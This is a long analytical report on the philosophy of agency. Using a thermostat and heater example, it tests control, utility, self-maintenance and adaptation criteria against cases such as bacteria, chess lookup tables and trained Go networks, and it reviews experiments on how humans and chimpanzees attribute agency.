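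By this standard, the lizard at the switch is an agent and the metal strip isn't. A flame fails because it has learned nothing. The bacterium also fails if it inherited its way of finding food, although it was the clearest agent on the self-maintenance account. A spider that spins a web without having learned how would fail as well, at least for that behavior, and many biologists would find this too strict.

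Artifacts can meet Dretske's condition. A chess program that learned by trial and error seems to meet it, while an equally strong program with hand-written rules does not. The two programs could be identical in every detail and differ only in their history, which is odd for a view about what is inside a system. Similarly, if an exact copy of the bird formed by chance, it would avoid the viceroy without having learned to, so on Dretske's account it wouldn't be acting for a reason. Defenders of accounts based on history usually accept this result.

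*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) bases agency on what a system does with its representations, not on where they came from. On this account, an agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and be able to choose the best one. The program at the heater arguably does this on a tiny scale, whereas a thermostat is agent-like only in a loose, metaphorical sense.

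One obvious objection is that a table listing the best action for every situation could produce the same behavior without comparing anything. Adlam and colleagues answer that no table could be large enough for a complex environment, because it would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays and goals. That is a good reason to expect real planners to have models. In the heater example, however, the table has only two entries, so only inspecting the program would show whether it plans.

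### Finding beliefs in a metal strip

Inspecting a system only helps if it is clear what would count as a belief. In a 2021 study of this question by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, an observer assigns a belief to each internal state of a device and assumes a model of how the device's inputs depend on the world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the device to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule gives when the old belief is updated on the input. McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for such an interpretation as relatively weak, and note that it is never unique.

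The thermostat's strip shows how weak they are. Suppose the room is cold or comfortable with equal chance each day, whatever happened the day before, and the strip is bent on cold days and straight on comfortable ones. At least three interpretations are consistent:

- The sensor is always right. A bent strip is certain that the room is cold.
- The sensor is always wrong. A bent strip is certain that the room is comfortable.
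- The sensor's readings have nothing to do with the room. Bent or straight, the strip thinks that cold and comfortable are equally likely.

The last interpretation works for any device. If inputs carry no information, Bayes' rule never changes a belief, so the observer can assign the same belief to every state. Looking inside a system therefore doesn't by itself prevent vacuous attributions of agency, because an observer can invent beliefs to fit the system's internal states as easily as utility functions to fit its behavior.

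Dretske could reply that meaning doesn't depend on the observer. The bent strip indicates cold, so it is a mistake to assume that the sensor is always wrong. This reply excludes the second and third interpretations but leaves a different ambiguity. The bird's internal state indicates monarchs, orange and black wings, and a likely stomachache. The bird is mistaken about the viceroy if the state means "monarch", but right if it means "orange and black wings". Learning narrows the choice, since the link with sickness gave the state its power, but it doesn't obviously leave only one answer.

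This objection applies less to Barandiaran and colleagues because their account doesn't rely on beliefs. Whether a bacterium starves doesn't depend on interpretation. But they concede that the modeler often decides which changes count as the system altering its interaction with the world and which are just part of that interaction.

### How a system transforms its input

Kagan and colleagues avoid questions of meaning altogether. They sort systems into three classes by what happens to information on its way through. If $I_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $R_t$ is the output, the classes are, leaving out random noise,

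$$\text{I: } R_t=\alpha_t I_t \qquad \text{II: } R_t=\mathcal T[I_t] \qquad \text{III: } R_t=\mathcal T_t[I_t],\quad \mathcal T_{t+1}=\mathcal G(\mathcal T_t,R_t).$$

A Class I system, such as a simple reflex, has no memory and only scales its input by some factor $\alpha_t$, so anyone who knows the factor can recover the input from the output. A Class II system can remember past inputs and can discard information, but its rule $\mathcal T$ stays the same. In a Class III system, such as a network of living neurons, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has just done. Kagan and colleagues propose that being a Class III system is necessary but not sufficient for being an agent.

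They simulated one system of each class. The first was a switch they call a thermostat. The second was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The third was a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline according to slow averages of its recent activity, much as some sensory receptors do.

| Measurement | Switch | Memristor | Self-adjusting memristor |
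|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against a smoothly alternating input | Two fixed levels of sensitivity | A loop that retraces itself | A loop that drifts |
| Sensitivity as the input speeds up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second | Constant | Settles to a constant | Rises clearly at about 30 to 40 seconds |
| Delay in following an abruptly alternating input | None | Small and fixed | Grows steadily |

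A loop is a sign of memory, because the same input gives different outputs depending on what came before. Kagan and colleagues tracked sensitivity by fitting straight lines to overlapping stretches of about four seconds. A drifting loop, a changing sensitivity or a growing delay suggests that the rule is changing.

These measurements use only inputs and outputs. Kagan and colleagues offer their classes as a supplement to behavioral evidence, which they consider inadequate by itself, but their tests also examine behavior, in more detail than usual.

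The switch is also a poor model of a thermostat, because it alternates on a fixed schedule regardless of its input. A real thermostat outputs "on" at both 5 and 10 degrees, so nobody can work out the temperature from its output. By the definitions above, a real thermostat is therefore in Class II, not Class I.

Nor is the line between Class II and Class III as firm as it looks. A memristor's current is $i_t=g_tV_t$, where $V_t$ is the voltage and $g_t$ is the conductance, the inverse of the resistance. In the equations that Kagan and colleagues use, the change in conductance depends only on its present value and on the current, so

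$$g_{t+1}=F(g_t,i_t).$$

This is the Class III equation, with the conductance as the changing rule and the current as the output. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because its law has a fixed form and fixed constants, but the self-adjusting memristor's equations do too. We can put both devices in Class II by calling the self-adjusting memristor's sensitivity a state, or both in Class III by calling the ordinary memristor's conductance a rule. The drift in the simulations is real, but it would stop if the self-adjusting memristor reached its target levels of activity.

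On a generous reading, a candle flame is also in Class III, since its heat melts wax and shortens the wick, and both affect how it burns next. Many cells qualify more clearly, because they adjust the sensitivity of their receptors. Kagan and colleagues can accept both results, since they offer only a necessary condition for agency. The condition is more useful for ruling systems out. A chess program whose settings no longer change after training seems to be in Class II at most, and therefore not an agent. Yet Kagan and colleagues give recurrent neural networks as an example of Class III, and those usually have fixed settings after training too.

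### Weighing what matters

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets an "agenthood minimum" of five elements: standing commitments, perception of the situation, appraisal of how much it matters, selection among permitted behaviors, and feedback that leads to revision. A system that entirely lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Ferreira infers agency from patterns of behavior over time, but scores systems on their specifications as well as their records, because some of the relevant structures may not show in a system's behavior.

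The thermostat partly meets the requirement for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, but no result changes how it behaves next time. It fails on appraisal. To appraise, a system must interpret its current input in light of something it keeps, such as a memory or a model of the situation, and it must weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule. A thermostat keeps its set point in memory, but it only checks whether the temperature is above or below that point.

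Ferreira also regards the set point as coming from outside. It is a minimal "mandate", a task that somebody gives the device and can take back. But having a mandate doesn't disqualify the thermostat, since Ferreira counts a coding program as an agent even though it has a mandate from its user. Ferreira also counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself, although it maintains nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject both programs because neither has a norm of its own.

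A flame doesn't appraise anything, so it is not an agent on this account. Ferreira doesn't discuss cells, but a bacterium might meet both requirements for appraisal if it compares the amount of food around it now with the amount a moment ago and adjusts its swimming by degrees.

A slightly better thermostat might also qualify as an agent on Ferreira's account. Suppose a heater records when people are usually home, multiplies the temperature gap by the chance that someone is there, and turns on if the result is large enough. It draws on a memory and gives more weight to a cold room when people are likely to be using it. If it also raised its estimate whenever someone came home unexpectedly, feedback would lead to revision. Ferreira could object that an element counts only if it plays the right part in organizing behavior, and recommends flagging cases where one borderline score decides the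 verdict. Here that score would depend on whether multiplying two numbers counts as weighing what matters.

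## Whether the two objections are one problem

Saying that a system pursues a target doesn't settle who decides what the target is, or when. Rosenblueth and colleagues leave this to whoever interprets the behavior. McGregor and colleagues let an observer study the whole policy and then choose a goal that matches it, whereas with MEG the observer chooses the target variables first. Barandiaran and colleagues say a system's own needs determine its norms. Abel and colleagues think any way of deciding is arbitrary.

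The two objections may have less to do with control and utility than with whether critics hold the target fixed or let it vary. Critics usually hold it fixed when discussing control and let it vary when discussing utility, which may be the only reason control accounts seem over-inclusive and utility accounts seem vacuous.

### The form of each objection

The complaint about thermostats concerns one fixed test and one system that passes it. The complaint about utility accounts has a different form:

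$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ there is some utility function } u \text{ that } \pi \text{ maximizes.}$$

Each policy may have a different $u$, as it does with indicator utilities. (The constant utility shows something stronger, since one function then fits every policy.)

Philosophers of economics call this an "all-and-some" statement. Mongin quotes a 1981 version from the economist Lawrence Boland: "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". Finding a function that someone doesn't maximize can't refute this, because a defender can always propose another. Mongin asks how Boland's reading could fit the standard theory, which has four specific axioms. Zadeh's remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something has the same form.

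An all-and-some statement can be false if "some" covers a limited range. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and a shopper buys two apples and four pears for $10. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys four apples and two pears, again for $10. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only $8, leaving $2 for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, the shopper must have preferred each basket to the other. No utility function that always ranks more fruit higher can fit both purchases, unless utility may also depend on the day of the week.

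### Choosing the target afterward

Critics of indicator utilities compare them to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. The main problem is that someone chooses the function after seeing the system's behavior, so the fit is guaranteed and reveals nothing about the system's aim. Some critics are wrong to add that a function with only two values isn't really a utility function, since a gamble with a 30 percent chance of a matching history has an expected utility of 0.3.

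Control accounts can have the same fault. The argument for this is original to this report. Suppose a heater counts as controlling the temperature if the room always ends up within some target set of temperatures. The table lists every possible target set in the heater example.

| Target | Policies that always reach it |
|---|---|
| Cold | None |
| Comfortable | Thermostat |
| Hot | None |
| Cold or comfortable | Thermostat, always off |
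| Comfortable or hot | Thermostat, always on |
| Cold or hot | Reversed |
| Cold, comfortable or hot | All, including the coin toss |

Every policy reaches at least one target. An observer who can choose the target afterward can therefore say that an always-off heater controls the temperature, with "cold or comfortable" as its target. If the target must leave out at least one temperature, the coin toss no longer counts as control, but all four deterministic policies still do.

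This resembles the result for utility accounts because a target set $G$ is equivalent to a utility function worth 1 inside the set and 0 outside it:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_G] = P(\text{final temperature is in } G).$$

Always reaching the target is the same as having an expected utility of 1, so this control account is a utility account with only two levels of utility.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* discusses a control account on which a goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points and compensates for disturbances. A marble in a bowl does both. Ernest Nagel, who defended the account, admitted that without a further condition the label "would apply to well nigh all processes" and would therefore be superfluous. That is close to vacuity but not quite there, since "well nigh all" leaves some processes out.

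If a system's target is whatever state it ends up in, it can't miss. Bedau points out that a malfunctioning system would then be assigned the wrong goal. A faulty thermostat that holds a room at 12 degrees instead of 20 would count as a perfect 12-degree thermostat. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) mentions a salmon swimming back to its home stream after the stream has dried up. The salmon never arrives, so an observer can't identify its goal from where it ends up.

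### Fixing the target beforehand

The next table shows which of the five policies pass if the observer chooses a comfortable room as the target before looking at any heater.

| Account | Target chosen afterward | Comfort fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the room always reaches the target | All five | Thermostat only |
| Utility: no other policy has a higher expected utility | All five | Thermostat only |

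The two objections are separate problems. Under both control and utility accounts, the test is vacuous if the observer can choose the target after seeing the system's behavior, because every system then passes, including the thermostat. Fixing the target beforehand removes the vacuity, but the thermostat still passes, and people still object to counting it as an agent.

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring more complexity. On one reading of this requirement, a goal-directed system needs at least two independent forces that restore it to its goal. In mammals, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, which keeps the blood near 90 percent water. A marble in a bowl has only gravity to restore it. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two restoring forces, and adding a magnet surely doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Bedau considers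 six conditions of this kind and argues that each one admits systems without goals, excludes systems with them, or both.

The result also depends on which target the observer fixes. If the target is "cold or hot", the reversed policy passes and the thermostat fails. A person who doesn't mind the cold might fail a test for comfort and still be an agent. Using one target for every system tests for a particular aim rather than for agency, so each system needs its own target.

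A target must also specify when to measure the result. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that even with a fixed ranking of states, what counts as maximizing depends on that time. If the room starts cold, a heater that is always on makes it comfortable after one step and hot after two, so whether the heater achieves comfort depends on when the observer looks.

### Control accounts that survive a free target

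Some control accounts require more than reaching a target, and these are not vacuous even if the observer may choose the target afterward.

Negative feedback requires the output to depend on the temperature, so "always on" and "always off" fail for any target. The reversed policy fails when the target is comfort, but it passes when the target is an uncomfortable room. It leaves a cold room alone, which is already uncomfortable, and corrects a comfortable room by making it hot.

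Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires convergence to a smaller set of states, which only the thermostat achieves in the one-step example. An observer can partly avoid this result by describing the room more coarsely. If the only states are "cold" and "not cold", a heater that is always on makes the room "not cold" from either starting state. If they are "comfortable" and "uncomfortable", the reversed policy always makes the room uncomfortable.

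No such description makes room temperatures converge under a heater that is always off. The heater leaves the temperature unchanged, so two rooms that differ at the start still differ at the end. The observer would have to describe temperatures one way at the start and another way at the end to make them converge.

Empowerment doesn't involve a target at all, so a jammed switch fails that test whatever anybody thinks the switch is for.

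A free target therefore makes an account vacuous only if the account requires nothing more than reaching the target. Utility accounts could adopt some of these extra requirements, such as that an agent's output depend on its input. But a thermostat meets all of them, so the objection about thermostats would remain.

### Whether the repairs transfer

Fixing the target in advance addresses vacuity but doesn't exclude the thermostat. Requiring an agent to change its policy when the effects of its actions change addresses over-inclusion and might also prevent vacuity. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond combine a utility function with such a requirement.

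In their framework, a context $c$ specifies how everything other than the system works, such as what each position of a switch does. Let $\pi_c$ be the system's policy in that context. In the main version of the definition, the system is an agent with utility function $U$ if its policy is always a best response:

$$\pi_c \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,c}[U] \quad\text{for every context } c.$$

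It is a *non-trivial* agent if its policy also differs between at least two contexts. This excludes an ordinary thermostat, which has the same policy in every context.

The extra condition doesn't require the change of policy to serve the utility function, so anything whose policy changes for any reason still counts as a non-trivial agent under a constant utility function. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the definition. For example, if an electrician damages the thermostat while swapping the effects of its switch, so that it sticks at "off", it follows the thermostat policy in the original context and "always off" in the new one. Both policies maximize a constant utility function, so the damaged thermostat is a non-trivial agent.

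One possible remedy is to require each policy to do strictly better in its own context than the other policy would have done there. This excludes constant utility functions, under which all policies tie. But the damaged thermostat still meets the requirement under a utility function that equals 0 if the room ends up cold and 1 otherwise.

| Context | Thermostat policy | Always off |
|---|---|---|
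| Original switch | **1** | ½ |
| Swapped switch | ½ | **1** |

Before the swap, the thermostat policy always avoids a cold room. After the swap, "off" supplies the heat, so a switch stuck at "off" makes a cold room comfortable and a comfortable room hot. Because this also avoids a cold room, the fault looks like an adaptation by a system that prefers to avoid the cold.

In this example, any combination of deterministic policies before and after the swap fits some utility function over final temperature. For each starting temperature, the system in effect chooses between two final temperatures. If its output changes after the swap, it reaches the same final temperature as before, which fits a preference for that temperature. If its output stays the same, it reaches the other one, which fits indifference between the two. The table shows how many of the 16 combinations pass each test.

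| Requirement | Utility chosen afterward | Comfort fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy in both contexts | 16 | 1 |
| Also, the policy changes | 12 | 1 |
| Also, each policy does better in its own context | 12 | 1 |

If the observer may choose the utility function afterward, requiring a change excludes only the four combinations in which nothing changes, and the proposed remedy excludes no more. If comfort is fixed as the target beforehand, the only remaining combination follows the thermostat policy before the swap and the reversed policy after it. In this example, excluding both the thermostat and the damaged thermostat requires both a fixed target and a change of context.

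The observer can infer a strict ranking of temperatures from what a system does before the swap, then use that ranking to judge what it does afterward, without knowing in advance that the target is comfort. Any of the four deterministic policies fails this test if it stays the same after the swap. Looking at behavior first is therefore harmless as long as the observer tests the inferred target on different behavior.

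Jørgensen and colleagues use the definition to work out when a group of systems is not a collective agent. Its weakness matters less for this purpose, because failing a definition that demands so little is strong evidence against collective agency. They prove that if no part's policy depends on context, the parts can't together form a non-trivial agent. The result requires that the higher-level description match the detailed one under the relevant changes and not merge inputs that the parts treat separately. For example, a hundred ordinary thermostats would not become a non-trivial agent by being in the same office building.

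### Targets that don't come from the behavior

A criterion that assigned each system a target without relying on the behavior to be explained would settle whether attributing agency is vacuous. There are several candidate criteria, and they sometimes assign different targets to the same system.

The target might be whatever state people take an interest in. Bedau objects that there would then be no goals without people, and that undiscovered forms of life would have none. Also, caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

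Bedau prefers to say that goal-directed behavior must be good for something that has interests of its own, whether or not anyone notices. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady flow of water keeps a whirlpool going in a bathtub, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which can't be better or worse off. If an animal kept its balance with an organ that worked like a marble in a bowl, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system, even though it would roll just as it does in an ordinary bowl.

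This criterion can distinguish the thermostat from the reversed policy, since people benefit from a comfortable room. It probably doesn't exclude the thermostat, because Bedau counts a steam engine's governor, a similar device that regulates speed, as a real case of goal-directedness. It also requires a theory of which things have interests, which Bedau defers.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) ties a system's goals to its viability, the conditions it needs to continue, rather than to a target that a designer assigns. A thermostat's set point would not qualify as a goal, for much the same reason as on Barandiaran and colleagues' account. To be an agent in the paper's strong sense, a system must maintain its own viability and also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of what hasn't happened yet.

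Okasha thinks behavior leaves a system's goal far too uncertain and suggests looking for an inner state that represents the goal. The system might compare that state with its actual situation and act to reduce the difference. This explains how the salmon can have a goal it will never reach. It also fits a digital thermostat that stores the number 20 and compares it with the sensor's reading, if the stored number counts as a representation.

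The same behavior can have different targets under different criteria. The philosopher Larry Wright gives the example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light show that they are keeping their light level constant, so Wright takes that to be their goal. But he says the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that the goal and the function can differ. Under a criterion based on natural selection, the plankton's target would therefore be constant oxygen or avoiding predators, while under one based on experiments it would be constant light.

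Experimenters can also change a target and see what an animal does. Okasha describes two tests by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In one, a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to stop valuing that food. If it keeps pressing, Dickinson considers the pressing a habit. In the other, the food starts to depend on a different action, and the rat has to be able to learn this.

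A thermostat arguably passes the test of changed value, since turning the dial changes what it does. But it fails the test of changed causes, which is much like swapping the effects of the switch. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha considers the test of changed causes too strict for animals in general, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. If Okasha is right, the test that excludes the thermostat would also exclude some animals that act for reasons.

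## What each repair admits and excludes on the same cases

Okasha's worry about animals applies to other attempts to exclude the thermostat. A stricter definition avoids counting non-agents as agents, but it risks excluding real agents. The four views differ over which mistake matters more.

The table applies five criteria to nine cases. Bold verdicts come from the paper that proposed the criterion, and the others follow from that paper's definitions. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose, not agency, so none of the verdicts on feedback is theirs. The targets for MEG are the flow of water for the rock, water in the lake for the river, a comfortable room for the heater and thermostats, winning for the two game players, and food for the bacterium. "Open" means that the verdict depends on a choice the criterion doesn't specify.

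| Case | Feedback regulation | Counterfactual adaptation | Agent-device comparison | MEG, target fixed in advance | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that blocks a pipe | No | **No** | Borderline (**no** for a falling stone) | Zero | No |
| River running to a lake | Open | No | No | Zero | No |
| Heater that is always on | No | No | Borderline | Zero | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | **No** | **Borderline** | Maximum | No |
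| Thermostat with its designers | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | High | Open |
| Lookup table that plays chess | Yes | No | Yes | High | No |
| Trained Go network that no longer learns | Yes | **Usually no** | **Yes** | High | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Open | Open | Above zero | **Yes** |
| Person | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | Open | Yes |

The verdict on the river depends on whether a water level counts as a signal. The person's MEG depends on which of many possible targets the observer picks, and the verdict on the designers' self-maintenance depends on whether they and the device form one self-sustaining system. Two verdicts on the bacterium are open. A single bacterium inherits its way of swimming, but its descendants can evolve a different one, so the verdict on adaptation depends on whether the system is the individual or the lineage. The verdict in the agent-device comparison depends on how much of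 the bacterium's behavior is described. A rule for swimming toward food is about as short as the goal of reaching food, but a list of everything the bacterium does is much longer than "it tries to survive".

No criterion clearly admits the rock, the river or the always-on heater, and none excludes a person. The criteria differ on the thermostat, the two game players and the bacterium.

### A lookup table that plays chess

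A lookup table stores one move for each position and does no calculation during the game. Chess programs use such tables for endings with only a few pieces. With king and rook against king, the three pieces can stand on the 64 squares in at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ ways, so a complete table would easily fit on a phone.

Suppose a typical position has 16 legal moves, two of which lead to the fastest checkmate. An observer who assumes that the table is trying to win quickly gives each of those two moves a probability of ½. An observer who treats it as a device, with a separate rule for each position, can only give each legal move in a new position a probability of 1/16. Every fast move therefore favors the agent description by a factor of 8. After ten new positions, the odds are

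$$8^{10} \approx 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

This depends on which devices the observer considers. A few simple rules also win this ending, though not always by the fastest route. A device that followed them would predict many of the table's moves.

MEG gives a similar result. If the target is a fast checkmate, each move adds $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats, which is three times the thermostat's score for a day. Neither measure depends on how the moves are chosen, so a lookup table and a grandmaster that made the same moves would get the same score.

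The adaptation test separates the table from the grandmaster. If a new rule limited the rook to four squares at a time, the table would keep prescribing longer moves, while the grandmaster would change plans. But a bigger table could also pass if it had a second set of 262,144 entries and an input indicating which rule was in force. So the test excludes only tables without entries for the change in question. Covering every combination of 20 possible rule changes would take $2^{20}$ sets of entries, or about 275 billion entries in all. Adlam and colleagues' argument that no table could be large enough for a complex environment relies on this kind of growth.

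### What it costs to exclude the thermostat

The adaptation requirement excludes the thermostat, the lookup table and usually the trained network. Kenton and colleagues partly make up for excluding the network by counting its training process as an agent, which helps someone who wants to know where a Go network's skill came from. This is less helpful to someone playing against the network, because the network still doesn't count as an agent even though it plays very well.

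The self-maintenance criterion has a greater drawback, since it excludes even a chess program that keeps learning and copes with new rules. But it settles whether the bacterium is an agent.

Kosoy's measure, which gives high scores to simple goals that only complicated policies can achieve, comes closest to avoiding the trade-off. It excludes the thermostat and can admit both game players. But a hunter who waits motionless for a deer scores no higher than a rock, at least for the time spent waiting.

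MEG with a fixed target admits the thermostat, which may be a false positive, along with the capable systems. But it can miss an agent whose goal nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may then be misleadingly low, and conclude that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

Orseau and colleagues give a probability, which leaves the choice between mistakes to whoever uses it. Suppose a false positive costs $F$ and a false negative costs $N$. Treating a system as an agent is then the better bet when its probability $p$ of being one satisfies

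$$p > \frac{F}{F+N}.$$

A safety inspector might think it nine times worse to miss an agent than to investigate a mere device. The threshold is then 0.1, and a thermostat with a probability of ½ is worth investigating. A court deciding whether to hold a system responsible might weigh the mistakes the other way, which would raise the threshold to 0.9 and exclude the thermostat. The inspector and the court can therefore agree about the device and still label it differently. Unfortunately, the inspector would also have to investigate the heater that is always on, since it too has a probability of ½ in the heater example.

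A false negative also matters less if the excluded system still has a useful description. Ferreira calls a thermostat with a set point a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. The term still indicates that the thermostat works on a person's behalf. But it wouldn't satisfy McCarthy or Dennett, who wanted to highlight what thermostats and people have in common.

### How readily people see agents

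All of this assumes that counting a thermostat as an agent is a mistake, or at least a drawback. The main evidence is that doing so seems wrong, so it matters how reliable such impressions are.

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) reports the best-known experiment on how people describe moving shapes. Thirty-four undergraduate women watched a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They then wrote down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. The one exception described a "large solid triangle" entering a rectangle, but even she called it "he" toward the end. The other 33 all said that the shapes moved the door, not the reverse.

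Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to interpret the shapes as people. In this group, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 18 said two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backward, and all but two still described human actions, although their stories varied more. These two groups are weaker evidence that people see agents spontaneously, because the questions asked what "kind of a person" each shape was.

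Heider and Simmel also designed the film to look like a fight and a chase, and had no film of random movement for comparison. More recent work has at least widened the range of stories. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested whether the effect would recur after 75 years, using 32 new animations and 66 participants. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review, animations of 13 to 23 seconds can convey many kinds of story besides conflict.

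*Agent tracking* takes the 1944 results to support a human tendency to see agency in certain patterns of movement, even without believing that a real agent is present. People in these experiments could see a triangle as angry without believing that it was. The impression of agency is therefore a poor guide to what people believe on reflection, much as a line in an optical illusion still looks longer after someone has measured it.

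Devices can produce the same impression. Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, mention a study in which changing the speed and path of a door was enough to make people attribute thought and intent to it. In each of their own five experiments, 80 participants watched short videos of two box-shaped robots on wheels and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. A person steered the robots by remote control, and the instructions called the robots "entities" to avoid suggesting that they had minds.

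In one experiment, participants watched videos of two robots. One always stopped in the gap between the two boxes closest together, while the other stopped beside various boxes. Participants rated the consistent robot higher on agency and the ability to have experiences. They also rated it higher on learning and sensitivity to context, though the videos were meant to show only that it had a regular destination.

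Flint's definition requires an optimizing system to end up in the same place, and a thermostat does this with temperature. So people's immediate impressions seem to favor control accounts, at least when the device moves around. This makes it harder to argue from intuition that thermostats can't be agents.

Influence had a less simple effect, and people apparently don't judge agency by how much a system causes to happen. In another experiment, one robot pushed a cube out of the way and the other stopped when it touched the cube. The robot that pushed scored higher for causing things to happen (67 versus 37), but participants rated the robot that stopped higher for agency and intelligence. Pohl and colleagues suggest that pushing looked mindless, while stopping made the robot look aware of its surroundings.

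Appearance also matters. In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2026), six chimpanzees chased virtual prey on a touchscreen against four competitors. Two competitors looked like monkeys and two were geometric shapes, and one of each kind moved toward the prey while the other stood still. Each chimpanzee had 240 trials that it could not win, and the researchers recorded whether it reacted emotionally to the competitor. The chimpanzees reacted much more to the monkeys than to the shapes, but whether the competitor moved made no significant difference.

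The result has two possible weaknesses. All six chimpanzees had already competed against a virtual elephant and gorilla, so they may have learned to expect rivals that look like animals. The heads of the stationary monkeys also bobbed slightly. But Rapport Munro and colleagues describe an earlier study with a similar result. Chimpanzees saw a human hand or a mechanical claw reach for one of two objects in exactly the same way. After the objects changed places, the chimpanzees' eye movements showed that they expected the hand, but not the claw, to reach for the same object again.

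A test based only on behavior has to treat the hand and the claw alike. If people are also influenced by appearance, they may see a thermostat as less of an agent partly because it is a plastic box on a wall, which would be a bad reason to exclude it.

Infants seem to use a better cue. Pohl and colleagues cite research in which 12-month-olds attributed intentions only to efficient actions. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* tested younger infants with an agent that went around a wall to reach an object. For one group the detour was necessary, and for another it was much wider than the wall required. An efficient detour suggests that the agent would take a shorter path if the wall were gone, which is close to what the adaptation test measures.

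None of these studies asked whether a thermostat is an agent. Orseau and colleagues say it would be informative to compare their measure with human judgments, but they didn't do so. Kagan and colleagues may well be right that most people would say no after thinking about it. That judgment is good evidence about how people use the word "agent", and anyone who uses it differently should warn readers. But it is weak evidence that thermostats differ from agents in some important way, because shape, apparent carefulness and a regular parking place all affect similar judgments.

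### Judging a definition by its predictions

Hallgren's standard treats calling something an agent as a choice of model, judged by its predictions, and doesn't rely on these impressions. But it requires a stated purpose. In an ordinary house where nothing about the heating changes, "it wants the room to be comfortable" predicts the thermostat's behavior perfectly, so a definition that excludes the thermostat loses a good prediction.

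If the purpose is to predict what a system will do after its surroundings change, a fair test would start with systems that behave alike now, such as a metal-strip thermostat and a lizard that has learned to work the switch. A forecaster would use each definition in turn to assign a probability that each system will change its policy. An experimenter would then change the surroundings, allow time for learning, and penalize each forecast by $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened.

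MEG and the agent-device comparison can't separate the lizard from the metal strip beforehand, because the two have the same policy. With equal numbers of each, the best forecast is 50 percent for every system, which gives a log loss of 1 bit each time. MEG may also mislead when policies differ only slightly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places.

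Requiring self-maintenance admits the lizard and excludes the metal strip. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure that living things will adapt and devices won't has a log loss of 0.15 bits when right and 3.32 bits when wrong. The average loss is lower than the 1 bit from always saying 50 percent only if the forecaster is right about more than 73 percent of the systems. The forecaster would be wrong about programs that learn and animals with fixed reflexes.

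The adaptation requirement would have an unfair advantage if the experimenter used the same change to classify the systems and to test the forecasts, because the forecaster would already know the answer. A fair comparison needs two different changes. The experimenter could classify the systems by swapping "on" and "off", then test the forecasts by restoring the original wiring and installing a skylight that warms the room by one level every day. With the skylight, a cold room becomes comfortable if the switch stays off and hot if it goes on.

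The heater with one extra bit of memory, which changes between the thermostat policy and the reversed policy after every failure, passes the first test. Under the skylight, a room that starts comfortable always ends up too hot, so the heater counts a failure on every such day and keeps changing policy. In the long run it follows the reversed policy on two days out of three, and therefore does the right thing in a cold room only two times in three. The lizard could learn to leave the switch off whenever the room is cold. Only experiments can show how often passing one test predicts passing another, and their results would also indicate how many kinds of change a system must cope with before it counts as an agent.

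This test requires changing how a system's actions work and waiting to see whether the system learns, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous. MEG is easier to calculate, but MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating it under such changes, which would require much the same experiments.

Better predictions wouldn't settle every use of the word "agent". Two biologists could agree about everything a bacterium will do and still disagree about whether starving is bad for it.
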